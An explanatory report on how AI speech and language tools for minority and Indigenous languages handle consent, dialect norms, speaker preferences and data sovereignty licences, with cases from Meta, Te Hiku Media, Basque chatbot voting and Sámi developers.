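Speakers had a say in what counted as their language. Meta commissioned recordings in named languages from one contractor, then had proficient speakers recruited by another contractor check samples for 206 languages. They found the wrong language code in 20 cases, nearly one in ten. They checked at most five recordings and ten transcripts per language, which was enough to catch a mix-up between two languages but too few to determine whose dialect the collection favours.

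Meta reports no sign that anyone felt financially pressured into taking part, but accepts that this could happen and that some communities may prefer volunteers. A speaker who signs a form and receives a fee has consented to the use of their own recording. If, as Keegan holds, a way of speaking belongs to a family and a tribe, more people would need to agree, and Meta does not describe asking them.

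### Partnerships

A company can also work with a government or a representative body from the start, as OpenAI did with Iceland in 2023. About 40 volunteers rated GPT-4's answers to help improve its Icelandic. Icelandic is the national language of a state, so it is not a minority language in the usual sense, and it has over a thousand times as much text as South Sámi. The arrangement is still relevant because it let speakers influence the choice of raters, which the developer usually controls. Forty people cannot represent every way of speaking Icelandic, but Icelanders at least have a government that can ask a company for a meeting and a school system whose standard the raters share, and few minority languages have both.

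Google worked with Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami, the national organisation of Inuit in Canada, before it added Inuktut to its translation service in 2024. Inuktut is a collective name for the Inuit dialects, which people write either in syllabics (signs that stand for whole syllables) or in Roman letters. Google offers both scripts, which is better than treating one as the only way to write the language, and takes little extra work because a program can convert between them. Dialect is harder to handle because a sentence in either script still has to use a particular dialect's words and endings, and a user who sees a familiar script may not notice that the dialect comes from another region.

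Consulting a national organisation gives the translator legitimacy that Whisper's Māori support lacked. But consultation does not control how people use the output, and when MIT Technology Review audited the Inuktitut Wikipedia in 2025, it found widespread machine translation. *Data colonialism and indigenous languages in AI* (2026) reviews projects in Irish, Māori, Guaraní and Inuktitut. It finds both good practice and failures among government schemes and collaborations with large companies, and concludes that the community's own power over the project is what matters.

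Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence leads the development of Latam-GPT, a free and open language model for Latin America. IC Magazine's *Indigenous Futures in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the model as incorporating Mapudungun, Rapanui, Guaraní, Nahuatl and Quechua alongside Spanish and Portuguese. Varinka Farren, who heads the technology organisation Hub APTA, told the magazine's readers that Indigenous peoples would have to take part in validating the model for it to succeed. Rodrigo Durán, the centre's general manager, expects the work to take at least a decade.

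Validation is useful, but it comes after someone has collected the text, and the Mapuche authorities who wrote to Gates wanted a say before the work began. Latam-GPT will also have to write Mapudungun in some alphabet. Microsoft's translators knew they were using Azümchefe and could have switched to another alphabet with enough work. A language model trained on mixed sources may use whichever alphabet is most common in them, or switch between two in a single answer. If the model were released openly, Ragileo users could fine-tune their own version, provided they had the texts, engineers and computers.

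In India, four technical institutes launched a set of tools called Adi Vaani in September 2025 for tribal languages such as Santali, Mundari and Bhili. IC Magazine also describes an app that translates between Gondi, Hindi and English. Nearly three million people speak Gondi, but it is not on the official list of languages in India's constitution. The researcher Gopesh Kumar Bharti says this absence hampers the language's preservation. It may also increase the app's influence, since a state is less likely to have paid anyone to standardise a language it has not recognised. A clerk or teacher unsure how to write a Gondi word could end up treating the app as the authority.

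### False phrasebooks and an unreadable notice

A bad tool may pose the greatest risk to people who have never used it. Pine and colleagues warn that sites such as Amazon sell vocabulary books for Indigenous languages that contain false information and name authors who do not exist. Their example is a book on Plains Cree, a language of western Canada. Amazon withdrew it after questions from the Indigenous broadcaster APTN News.

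They call these books AI-generated, which is the most likely explanation for a supply of cheap books by invented authors. But a careless person could have produced any one of them by copying a bad word list and making up an author's name. The harm to a beginner is the same either way. An English learner would quickly discover that a phrasebook was nonsense, but someone learning Plains Cree in a city may own only one book and know no fluent speakers. An invented word they memorise may then turn up in a classroom or on a sign.

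Pine and colleagues' other example probably did not involve AI. After a typhoon hit western Alaska in September 2022, the US disaster agency FEMA sent out information about financial help in Alaska Native languages, but readers could not understand it. Their statement describes the text as "believed to be AI-translated". Journalists who investigated in January 2023 traced much of the Yup'ik wording to a collection of texts recorded in Siberia in the 1940s. Somebody at the translation contractor had apparently copied words from it and strung them together. A person could have done this without a language model, and the source of the words makes it unlikely that one was used.

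In the case of the Alaska notices, a contractor delivered text in a language its client could not read, and the client published it for people who had just lost property in a storm. One fluent reader could have quickly stopped its publication. An agency that replaced the contractor with a chatbot would save money but still be unable to check the text, and the chatbot's version would probably look more convincing.

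### The companies' case for broad coverage

Meta's engineers respond to this criticism by arguing that most languages would otherwise have nothing. Their automatic speech recognition (ASR) system covers more than 500 languages that no earlier system did. They argue that even a modest tool can make an archive of oral history searchable, and that young people drift towards languages that work on their phones. "Not building ASR for long-tail languages is itself a decision", they write. Specialists who fear doing harm may avoid small languages, and so never contact communities that would have welcomed their help.

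This is a serious argument, and the Hula project shows that people with little money will gladly use a big company's tools if the tools work. The value of the new coverage depends on the error rate. In the languages that were new to Meta's 2025 training data, a model trained on the new recordings still got 22.6% of letters wrong on average. If errors were spread evenly, only about 28% of five-letter words would be correct, though in reality errors cluster and some languages do much better than the average. Such a transcript might help an archivist locate a story, but a pupil who copied spellings from it would learn many mistakes.

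The main point in Meta's favour is that others can improve its models without its permission. For example, fine-tuning its smallest general model on about nine hours of transcribed Upper Sorbian speech cut the share of letters it got wrong from 10.4% to 2.9%. The training took about an hour but used 32 specialised processors, which few language societies own. For a language outside the list, a speaker can give another version of the model a few transcribed recordings and get a rough transcription without any training. A group that did this would choose its own examples, and so its own spelling.

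Pine and colleagues, by contrast, object that open release lets anyone reuse a language that Meta obtained without proper consent. They want companies to publish nothing openly unless a community language authority agrees. They also fear that exaggerated promises draw money away from the steady local work that keeps people speaking their languages. Meta doesn't ask who downloads its models, which allows the Sorbian society to fine-tune one and also allows a stranger to use the voice of someone's dead relative in an advertisement.

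One can accept much of Meta's argument for speech recognisers without accepting it for synthetic voices. A recogniser only transcribes what people say, even if it does so poorly, but a synthetic voice represents all of a language's speakers with one accent, often one person's. *Omnilingual ASR* came with recognisers and no synthetic voices, but by then the voices from 2023 had been available to download for more than two years.

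## Surveys and interviews: what speakers want

Meta's engineers and their critics in Canada both make claims about what would help speakers of small languages, and researchers have asked some of those speakers. Most of those who answered want language technology of some kind, but many are wary of tools that write or speak their language for them.

### Tools that listen and tools that write

The most detailed answers come from speakers of German dialects and of Low German, a regional language of northern Germany. Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues ran an online questionnaire for three weeks in autumn 2023 for *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (2024). They spread it by word of mouth and through social media, mailing lists and heritage societies, and 327 dialect speakers completed it. Respondents rated how useful they would find various tools for their own dialect. The table gives the share in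 favour of each.

| Tool | If it only has to understand dialect | If it has to write or speak dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant | 71% | 48% |
| Chatbot | 52% | 34% |
| Transcription of speech | 61% | 58% |
| Reading text aloud | not applicable | 47% |
| Spelling or grammar checker | not applicable | 25% |

Some respondents worried that a tool's dialect would differ too much from their own. Respondents liked spelling checkers least, with 59% against. Several said they spell words the way people in their area say them, and did not want software changing their spellings to an arbitrary standard. Two-thirds of respondents write their dialect at least occasionally, mostly in text messages, and 65% oppose a standard spelling for it.

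South Sámi teachers, who want a checker and a clear standard, would find this odd, but nearly all German dialect speakers can write Standard German when they need to be formal, so they don't need their dialect for dealing with a tax office. In Switzerland, dialect has high prestige and Standard German is often kept for writing. The 46 Swiss respondents were even less keen on checkers than those from Germany and Austria, though 87% wanted an assistant that understood them. The 58 Low German speakers, whose language is in decline and has several competing spelling systems, were more in favour of checkers and a standard spelling. Blaschke and colleagues also cite surveys of Breton, Basque, Karelian and Sardinian speakers in which more people wanted spelling checkers than did not.

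People who wanted a standard spelling also tended to favour tools that write or speak dialect, although the link was fairly weak. Opinions about a chatbot therefore partly reflect opinions about standard spelling, and a developer who asks only about the chatbot may misread the answers. In South Tyrol, Platzgummer and colleagues expect dialect speakers to use Standard German with their devices, since most consider themselves proficient in it. They think this poses only a remote risk to the dialect at present.

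Irish organisations are asking for AI tools that people can talk to. The *AI na Gaeilge Gap Analysis and Stakeholder Insights Report* (2026), commissioned by Údarás na Gaeltachta, the development agency for Ireland's Irish-speaking districts, lists three priorities for public services: voice-based chatbots, a conversational assistant for Irish speakers of all abilities, and spoken, interactive language teaching. Stakeholders in a study of public services don't represent all Irish speakers, but the demand makes sense, because someone who rings a public office and reaches an English-only machine can't use Irish at all. The voice would still need a dialect, and a listener in Connemara may struggle to follow one from Donegal.

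### Elders, teachers and learners

In *Not always about you* (2022), Liu, Richardson and colleagues surveyed 23 language teachers from four Indigenous communities in North America. Five were Master Speakers, fluent speakers who teach apprentices by talking with them, and most of the others were second-language speakers. Nearly all (22) thought learning apps could be useful, 20 said the same of software that splits words into their meaningful parts, and 19 of speech recognition.

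The researchers had picked the tools, and it is easy to agree that something "could be" useful. The teachers' comments are more informative. One objected that speech recognition brings linguists funding, takes money away from communities and creates no new speakers. Those who liked video processing wanted to watch elders' mouths and faces as they talked. Another teacher valued old written records because they would let people "speak in the old style again".

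Some of these teachers wanted help to sound more like the elders. This matters for the dispute over norms because it suggests that second-language speakers don't always want a tool to accept the way they already talk. But these teachers are an unusually committed group, and a teenager who has had two hours of lessons a week may have other priorities.

Karuk, a language of northern California, has about 25 speakers. One elder, a Master Speaker, told the researchers that learning from books was fine, but that all the speakers should meet at least once a month so that anyone who lacked a word could ask the others. Another talked about sitting alone and thinking of the friends he used to laugh with, who had died. Liu and colleagues conclude that people who record elders have to leave time for grief. Neither elder was asking for software, and the monthly meeting is similar to Steven Bird's preferred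 approach of putting learners in touch with people.

Eight of the 77 Hula translators in Papua New Guinea filled in a questionnaire about their translation site and gave it an above-average score for ease of use. They valued audio as a way to capture correct pronunciation, and asked to see similar sentences that others had already translated. Olewale and colleagues treat these responses as feedback on the design, but showing translators each other's sentences would also affect the norms of written Hula, because they would probably start to copy each other's choices.

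### Soon, later or not at all

*Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (Mager, Mager and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 22 activists, teachers and community leaders from Indigenous peoples of the Americas, including speakers of Quechua, Nahuatl and Zapotec. The researchers found participants through project websites, social media and personal contacts, and asked them 12 questions about automatic translation, many with room for comments. A strong majority thought a translator would benefit their language. Respondents mentioned hospitals, government offices, teaching and the language's status.

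Participants split almost evenly, about 12 to 10, on whether to publish an experimental system. Supporters thought people could correct a poor translator over time, while opponents feared learners would pick up its mistakes in the meantime. The invented words in the South Sámi translator suggest that this fear is reasonable. The users who correct Fotheidil's Irish transcripts show how the supporters' plan could work, although a transcript is easier to check than a translation because the user can listen to the recording.

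One respondent expected the number of variants to make a translator unprofitable and tempt experts to standardise the language, which would be "a tremendous mistake". Others did not want machines to translate ceremonies, healers' songs or Western religion. Manuel Mager belongs to a community in Mexico where, according to the paper, Christians using a translated Bible set off an internal conflict. Mager and colleagues advise builders of very large multilingual systems to avoid the Bible unless they have a close relationship with each community, whereas Meta had consulted Christian ethicists.

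Some objections would remain even if the translator were perfect, because better translation leaves speakers with less privacy. Communities sometimes hold assemblies in their own language partly because outsiders cannot follow, and families use their language to keep conversations private.

Enthusiasm is much more common in larger surveys. In *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* (2025), 59.5% of respondents were enthusiastic about technology for their regional language and not worried, and another 33.3% were enthusiastic but a little worried. About 7% were unenthusiastic. But this was question 50, and people with no interest in the subject may have quit before reaching it. Indonesia's regional languages also include Javanese, which has tens of millions of speakers and is in a very different situation from Karuk.

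A developer could also ask people who have worked with communities for years. For *It's how you do things that matters*, Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson (2024) interviewed 17 researchers on language technology projects with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities in Australia. All of them emphasised that a project must start with a community need. Some wanted better tools for searching archives. Others, much like Bird, wanted more work on shared languages such as Aboriginal English and Kriol, which people use to deal with schools and hospitals.

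These interviews are second-hand evidence about speakers, and better evidence of how projects go wrong. Most of the 17 interviewees were not Indigenous, and the interviewers, who did the work at Google Research, started with researchers they already knew. Several interviewees suggested designing a tool with one community and letting others adapt the template, which saves work at the start of each new project. Several also wanted recordings and documents kept in archives that communities can keep using, because apps and websites don't last. Cooper and colleagues also advise going through bodies that represent the community. If Microsoft had done this and picked the right body, the Mapuche authorities would have had more of a hearing than they got.

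### Who gets asked

Activists answer surveys more readily than other people do. In the German survey, 115 of the 327 respondents were involved in preserving their dialect, and they were keener than the rest on translation, synthetic voices and even spelling checkers. Leaving them out barely changed which tools ranked highest, but the other 212 had also chosen to spend ten minutes on a questionnaire about dialects and technology, so they may have been more interested in the subject than most speakers. The scale ran from "useful" to "not useful", so it did not distinguish people who found a tool boring from those who thought it would do harm.

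Mager and colleagues did not choose their 22 respondents at random, and they say the answers do not represent the respondents' peoples. Even in a random sample of that size, percentages near 50% would have a margin of error of about 21 points either way, and the uncertainty in a non-random sample is harder to state. Online recruitment is especially likely to miss elders who don't use the internet, who are often the people whose speech a tool is supposed to preserve.

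Some consultation is even more limited. The section on community feedback in *Advancing Uto-Aztecan Language Technologies* (2025), a paper about Comanche, is based on an interview with one man of Comanche and Rarámuri heritage. Nobody had passed either language on to him. His view is still useful, and Platzgummer and colleagues argue that surveys should include learners and non-speakers, but he could not have told the researchers whether their Comanche was correct.

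Interviewing people one at a time can also be the wrong method, because their separate answers may not match what they would decide together. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) describes "yarning", an Aboriginal practice of telling stories in a group, which fits a custom of putting the group before the individual.

Better samples are possible. The Journal reports on a representative survey of attitudes to Irish from summer 2025, with 1,498 respondents across the island and a margin of error of four points. Such a survey shows the views of the general public, most of whom do not speak Irish every day. South Sámi has only 500 speakers, so a patient researcher could try to ask nearly all of them.

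### Voting on Basque

Developers often train chatbots on ratings from people who are shown two answers and asked which is better. People who keep choosing one construction over another are helping to set a norm, even if they think they are only rating a chatbot.

The preferences used to train a model need not come from people who speak its language. *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages* (2024) describes a Basque model whose developers translated a collection of almost 64,000 examples that GPT-4 had rated in the original English.

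In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) asked Basque speakers to compare 21 chatbots. About 1,680 volunteers cast 12,890 votes over 14 days. Anyone aged 14 or over who spoke some Basque could take part. Most had a university degree and a high or native level of Basque. Each volunteer typed a question, read answers from two unnamed chatbots, and chose a winner or a tie, once for content and once for the quality of the Basque. Volunteers whose two choices conflicted then chose which answer was better overall.

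The researchers turned the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength, θ. The chance that chatbot A beats chatbot B is

P(A beats B) = e^θA / (e^θA + e^θB)

Two chatbots of equal strength each have a 50% chance. To make the scores easier to read, the researchers multiplied the strengths by 400 and added 1,000, so an average chatbot scores 1,000. The last column below comes from a separate test that uses questions from official Basque exams.

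| Chatbot | Score for content | Score for language | Exam questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1183 | 1093 | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1150 | 1082 | 82% |
| The researchers' own large model | 1127 | 1083 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without Basque training | 766 | 783 | 34% |

Voters clearly noticed bad Basque, since they ranked the untrained Llama far behind. The top three models' language scores differ only within the margin of error, although their exam scores are up to 14 points apart. Voters may have missed mistakes that an examiner would catch, or the exam may test rare words and fine points that seldom come up in requests such as one for an omelette recipe. Companies have since replaced both commercial models, but the gap between what readers notice and what examiners mark will probably persist.

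The researchers told every chatbot to answer in formal standard Basque, so a Bizkaian volunteer who would rather read the dialect form *barri* than the standard *berri* had no such answer to vote for. The volunteers were judging how well each chatbot wrote the Basque academy's standard.

The researchers also offered prizes based on activity. This brought in more votes, but it attracted people who clicked through quickly to win, and the researchers had to find and ban them.

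### When learners outnumber first-language speakers

Suppose 100 people vote on two ways to say in South Sámi that someone came through a door. The ordinary phrase uses the word for "door frame", while the one copied from Norwegian means that the person crashed through the door. In this invented example, 30 voters are first-language speakers, and 80% of them choose the ordinary phrase. The other 70 are learners, and only 30% of them choose it. The ordinary phrase gets 24 votes from first-language speakers and 21 from learners, so it loses by 45 to 55.

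If *f* is the share of votes that first-language speakers cast, the general formula is

share for the door frame = 0.8 × *f* + 0.3 × (1 − *f*)

The door frame wins only if *f* is above 40%. The share of votes determines the result, and it can differ from the share of people.

| Who votes | First-language share of votes | Share for the door frame |
|---|---|---|
| 30 first-language speakers and 70 learners, one vote each | 30% | 45% |
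| The same people, with first-language votes counted twice | 46% | 53% |
| 60 first-language speakers with one vote each, 40 learners with three each | 33% | 47% |

In the last row, first-language speakers are most of the people but still lose because the learners are more active. A prize for activity could easily have that effect. Counting some votes twice reverses the result in the second row, but someone has to choose the weight and decide who qualifies as a first-language speaker. That reopens the argument over who has authority, which the vote was supposed to avoid.

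A simpler remedy is to tell voters to choose a tie when they are unsure. If 40 of the 70 learners did so and the rest split as before, the door frame would win by 33 votes to 27. The Basque ballot offered ties, but its instructions described a tie as meaning that both answers were equally good or bad.

Learners may also defer to first-language speakers more than the example assumes. In *Welsh Accents and Social Identity* (2025), listeners judged the accents of traditional Welsh speakers more favourably than those of new speakers, which they largely described as deviating from the traditional ones. A vote on synthetic voices might therefore favour the older accent. That would please many elders, but new speakers using the tool would constantly get the impression that they sound wrong. Learners can also notice an unfamiliar accent far more easily than a misused word for "door".

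Even if only first-language speakers had a vote, they would not all agree. For *Irish-BLiMP* (2025), three native Irish speakers were asked to choose the correct sentence from pairs in which one was supposed to be wrong. They matched the answer key 90% of the time on average, and their agreement rate was 77%. *Irish-BLiMP* presents this as confirmation that the pairs are clear, but the averages do not show whether the roughly 10% of choices that went against the key were slips or reflected forms that are normal where the speaker grew up.

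Dialects are harder to account for than learners, because weighting votes by fluency does not help a small dialect against a large one. An Ulster speaker and a Munster speaker may both have spoken Irish from birth. The Bradley–Terry model also gives each chatbot a single score across all voters. If half the voters always preferred an Ulster voice and the other half a Munster one, both voices would get the same score, and a developer might conclude that voters had no preference. Scoring each dialect group's votes separately would reveal the split.

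Replacing the voters with machine judges would not help either. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) studied Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. Native speakers scored a Yandex model's language at 3.82 and that of the much older GPT-2 at 2.33, but machine judges rated GPT-2 slightly higher.

Votes are a good way to find out which answers people find clear and useful, and this doesn't require a language academy. They are much weaker evidence of correctness, because a majority can make a form common without knowing what it used to mean. Sainz and colleagues have published the Basque votes so that developers can train later models on them. Those developers will have to decide whether a vote from a fourteen-year-old learner who took part to win the raffle should count as much as one from a retired Basque teacher.

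## Data sovereignty: laws, licences and consent

Any developer may train a chatbot on the Basque votes, because the researchers published them. Many Indigenous communities want much tighter control over recordings of their elders. *Data sovereignty* is a people's right to govern the collection, storage and use of data about them, including recordings and texts in their language. Declarations, principles and licences are meant to give that right some force, but most work only if the company using the data cooperates.

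### From health surveys to speech

The movement grew out of statistics. Governments and universities in Canada had long studied First Nations (the Indigenous peoples other than the Inuit and Métis) and kept the results. In 1998, First Nations representatives who were running their own health survey drew up the principles now known as OCAP: ownership, control, access and possession. Possession is distinct from ownership because a First Nation can own its recordings and still have to ask a university archive for a copy.

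*How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) describes similar concerns among Māori. The 2018 census missed 16% of the population and nearly a third of Māori, and the statistics office filled the gaps with records from other government agencies. Privacy law mostly gives rights to individuals, but technology companies can draw conclusions about whole groups. For example, a developer can use recordings of a few dozen northern Māori speakers to build a voice with the accent of thousands of people who never consented.

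In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Scientists already had the FAIR principles, which encourage them to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE adds questions about who benefits from sharing the data and who has the authority to allow it.

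The broadest text is the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. Article 13 recognises the right of Indigenous peoples to revitalise, use, develop and pass on their languages, oral traditions and writing systems. Article 31 recognises their right to control and protect their cultural heritage, their traditional knowledge and their intellectual property in both. Article 13 therefore bears more on who decides correct usage, and Article 31 on who controls data. The phrase "free, prior and informed consent" appears only in other articles, including Article 11, which calls on states to provide redress for cultural and intellectual property taken without such consent.

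| Instrument | What it covers | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| UN Declaration, Articles 13 and 31 | Languages, writing systems, heritage and knowledge | No company directly; Canada and British Columbia have passed laws that commit their governments to follow it |
| OCAP | Data about First Nations in Canada | Whoever accepts it in a contract or research agreement |
| CARE | Indigenous data anywhere | Nobody, unless a contract or funder requires it |
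| A licence | One dataset or tool | People who accept it, or who would break the law by copying without it |

New Zealand law recognises the Māori language as a *taonga*, a treasure, but Kukutai notes that the country has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. She concludes that the best defence may be Māori communities themselves.

Speakers of Irish, Romansh or Low German get little from these texts, because states don't generally treat them as Indigenous peoples. They have to rely on copyright, data protection law and whatever they can negotiate.

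### Four sets of terms

A licence is permission with conditions. It has force because the law, usually copyright or contract law, would otherwise forbid the use. Copyright can protect a recording or a story, but nobody holds the copyright in a language or an accent.

Te Hiku Media, the Far North radio station, has a family of licences named after *kaitiakitanga*, which roughly means guardianship. Its *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers the API that lets other people's software use its speech tools. The station remains guardian of the tools, and contributors remain guardians of the recordings they submit. According to Kukutai, users must sign a legally binding agreement not to use the tools for surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data, building Māori corpora or anything else that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty.

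The terms are different for Rongo, Te Hiku Media's pronunciation app. Recordings stay on the user's device unless the user decides to share them. Under the app's licence, the station becomes a shared recording's guardian and may use the recording to improve its models.

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) builds on Creative Commons, a family of standard licences that let anyone reuse a work on simple conditions. Koros and Ogonjo (2025) object in *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* that standard licences treat all users of African datasets alike. *An experiment in equitable data licensing* (Tarkowski, 2026) compares a researcher in Nairobi with a multinational company. Both get the same terms, but the company has the computers, staff and money to release a product before anyone local can. NOODL therefore has tiered terms, which are easier for developers in the Global South, and includes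 duties to share benefits with the communities that created the data.

Where a user lives is only a rough guide to how much help they need. Te Hiku and the Sámi developers in Tromsø both work in rich countries, so a rule based on geography alone could put them in the same tier as Google. The tiers have had little testing in practice. The licence's best-known use is at Kenya's Maseno University, for data in Dholuo, a language of Kenya and Tanzania (CIPIT's *NOODL* dates this to 2025). In an April 2026 report for the Mozilla Foundation, whose data projects had supported the licence's development, Tarkowski still called the licence an experiment with a single dataset.

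*The Esethu Framework* (2025) describes a South African scheme that charges for licences and uses the income to enlarge the dataset. *Swivuriso* (2025), a paper on a South African speech collection, adds that the money supports local employment. The first Esethu dataset contains recordings of native isiXhosa speakers reading aloud, and fine-tuning on it improved speech recognition by up to 4.6%. The recordings are evidently useful, but the scheme also needs enough paying customers.

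**Mozilla Data Collective.** This is a platform on which communities and other owners share datasets under licences they choose themselves. Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service* (2025) leave most of the responsibility with the provider of the data:

- The provider promises that it has every necessary permission and consent.
- The provider licenses the data directly to each downloader and must enforce that licence itself.
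- The provider covers Mozilla's costs if a dispute with a downloader causes any.
- Mozilla claims no ownership, but it gets exclusive hosting rights unless the provider opts out.

The terms also ban data that someone could reasonably use to create biometric identifiers, unless Mozilla approves an exception in writing. Recordings of recognisable voices might fall under that ban, although the terms list voice recordings among the things people can share. A small volunteer-run language society would want a lawyer to review these terms, but it could publish its data without giving up ownership. The Mozilla Foundation has also announced a payment system in which providers set a price and keep all of it, while downloaders pay Mozilla a further 5%.

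### Three tests

| | A company asks permission | A company scrapes the data anyway | A speaker withdraws a recording after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaitiakitanga | It signs an agreement, and Te Hiku can refuse | Te Hiku must go to law | The guardian decides |
| Nwulite Obodo | It already has permission, on terms that depend on where it is | The dataset's owner must go to law | Depends on what the collector promised the speaker |
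| Esethu | It pays, and the money funds more recordings | The owner must go to law, and loses the fee | Depends on what the collector promised the speaker |
| Mozilla Data Collective | It accepts the provider's licence before downloading | The provider must go to law; Mozilla may close the account of a user who broke its rules | The provider can stop sharing the data |

All four can work when a company is willing to comply. They differ mainly in who has to do the work of arranging permission. Te Hiku considers requests and can judge each one by Māori custom, while NOODL sets its conditions in advance, so neither side has to correspond about each use.

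These licences can do little about scraping. A company that never accepted the terms hasn't broken an agreement, so the owner has to show that the copying broke copyright or some other law, perhaps in a foreign court. Countries differ on whether training a model on copyrighted work needs permission. The owner also has to discover the copying, which is hard when companies don't publish lists of their training data.

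Technical measures may help more. The Mozilla Foundation lists watermarks and tags that differ for each downloader, so an owner who finds a stray copy could trace who leaked it. It also lists data poisoning, which means planting flaws that spoil a model trained on the data. This may be a reasonable defence for photographs, but it could backfire for a small language, because a model trained on spoiled recordings might still reach the public and expose learners to flawed speech.

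Withdrawing consent is partly a technical problem. The 2,500 people who recorded sentences for Te Hiku in 2018 gave 310 hours, or about seven and a half minutes each. In a speech recogniser trained on 5,000 hours, one person's share is about 0.0025%. Deleting that person's files is easy, but removing their effect on the model generally means retraining it without them, which would make no noticeable difference to its accuracy. A sensible promise would be to delete the files at once and leave them out of the next round of training.

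A single speaker, however, may have supplied all the recordings for a synthetic voice. If that person withdraws, the builder has to retire the voice, but copies on other people's computers will still work. The Rongo licence has no procedure for withdrawing a recording. In the Canadian statement that criticised Meta, Pine and colleagues call for consent to be "continued" as well as free, prior and informed. They want companies to ask again before deploying or distributing a model, its training data or synthetic speech. That would let a speaker stop the release of a voice while the builder still has the only copy.

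### The open-source objection

The Sámi developers in Tromsø share most of Te Hiku's aims but doubt its method. Wiechetek and colleagues call the licences a good strategy but object that they block a lot of legitimate open-source use. Open-source software depends on people reusing code and data without asking permission, and they can't all write to a small team each time. They also think the large companies that ignored copyright when they took the text are unlikely to respect a new licence, so it would mainly inconvenience people who obey it.

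Te Hiku Media acknowledges in *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) that it is too small to respond to every request, and says it gives priority to Indigenous communities and the people who support them. The risk of delay grows when a project combines sources. If a student wants to use ten collections and each custodian answers 80% of the letters it gets, the chance of hearing back from all ten is about 11%.

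Te Hiku's main reply is that openness doesn't benefit everyone equally, because most Indigenous people lack the computers and engineers to use a public dataset. Publishing one therefore mostly helps outsiders, who may then sell what they build back to Indigenous people. Wiechetek and colleagues also object to that kind of sale. Te Hiku has turned away several companies that asked for its data, so a licence can have some effect even if it stops only the companies that care about their reputation.

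Standard open licences can also restrict reuse more than they appear to. Van Gassen (2026) checked the licences of more than twenty families of African language data in *Open but Incompatible*. Two common Creative Commons licences conflict: data that users must share on the same terms cannot be published in a single dataset with data that bans commercial use. A third type of licence bans adaptations, which rules out even splitting the text into tokens or adding grammatical labels. These restrictions weaken the case for the status quo, but they should also worry people who write new licences, since every unusual condition makes datasets harder to combine.

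The Tromsø group's solution was to ask for permission once, for a stated purpose. The Sámi political leadership authorised its work, and in return the group promised to make its tools publicly available, which it has done. Most writers were willing to let the developers use their texts to build tools, as long as nobody published the texts in full. The newspaper *Ávvir* donated every volume from 1996 onwards, and the collected texts remain closed.

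That works well for a spelling checker, which contains words and rules, not people's sentences. It would be riskier for a language model, which can sometimes reproduce passages it was trained on, so an open model could leak parts of a closed collection. Te Hiku's caution makes more sense for language models. NOODL's standing permission for less wealthy users would resolve much of the Sámi objection if someone fixed how it treats Indigenous groups in rich countries.

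A much larger project faces the same disagreement. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation announced a coalition of 60 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation. The coalition hopes to reach more than three billion people in underrepresented languages over five years. In the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, the partners promise to gather data with consent and to make non-proprietary data "open to every builder". A community that agreed to the collection of its data might well object to making that data open to every builder. Pollard (2026) reports in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* that the coalition was still working out its governance.

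### Who can agree on behalf of a language

One person can consent to the use of their own recording, but it is much less clear who can consent to a model of the whole language, particularly when its speakers live in several states. The Sámi have elected parliaments in Norway, Sweden and Finland, while Kurdish speakers in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria have no common representative body. Maseno University can license its Dholuo data, but Dholuo speakers in Tanzania had no obvious way to take part in that decision.

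Suppose a company asks for South Sámi recordings to build a language tool, and the Sámi Parliament in Norway agrees while the one in Sweden refuses. If each body decides only about recordings from its own country, the company can go ahead with the Norwegian ones. Speakers in Sweden will have protected their recordings, but they will still come across a tool that writes South Sámi the way people in Norway do. If both bodies have to agree, Sweden's refusal also deprives schools in Norway of a tool they may badly want.

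The first rule seems better for a recogniser, which does little harm to people who don't use it. The case for requiring wider agreement is stronger for a chatbot or a voice, because it presents one side's usage as the language of both. A builder could reduce the problem by labelling the system with the variety it uses, for example South Sámi from Norway.

Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems* reports that Melissa Omino, a Kenyan legal scholar who helped design NOODL, separates language communities, who keep a language going, from data communities, who create datasets in it. The two can overlap very little. For example, a university and forty paid students may own a collection of recordings, and the law may let them license it without a mandate from any villager. Omino wants language communities to have ownership, not only to give consent.

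**Checking a mandate.** Someone who claims to represent a people may not. A programme for Indigenous data projects that started in 2026 had to decide what proof it would accept. The GovLab's *New Commons Incubator for Indigenous Languages and Cultures*, the application form, lists four kinds:

1. a letter from a relevant Indigenous leader or body
2. a memorandum of understanding with an Indigenous governing body
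3. other documents that show broad community support or a process of free, prior and informed consent
4. vetting by an expert whom the programme's steering committee recognises

Applicants who aren't Indigenous must supply evidence of this kind, though a draft letter is enough at first. The evidence is optional for applicants who identify as Indigenous. This spares them from having to prove their identity to a panel in New York, but it also assumes that a member of a people can speak for the whole group.

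The 2005 Mapuche dispute shows how badly such checks can go wrong. Some Mapuche leaders opposed the Windows project while other Mapuche worked on it, so either side could have produced a letter. A single letter is evidence of only some support, so a company should also ask who is likely to object, and talk to them before it signs anything.

### Sacred material and the voices of the dead

In an opinion piece for UN Chronicle (2026), two United Nations University researchers argue that AI systems must leave room for knowledge that communities protect, share only under their own protocols or choose not to digitise at all. Choosing not to digitise is simple only when nobody has recorded the knowledge yet. Linguists and collectors recorded a great deal of such knowledge long ago, and much of it is in distant archives.

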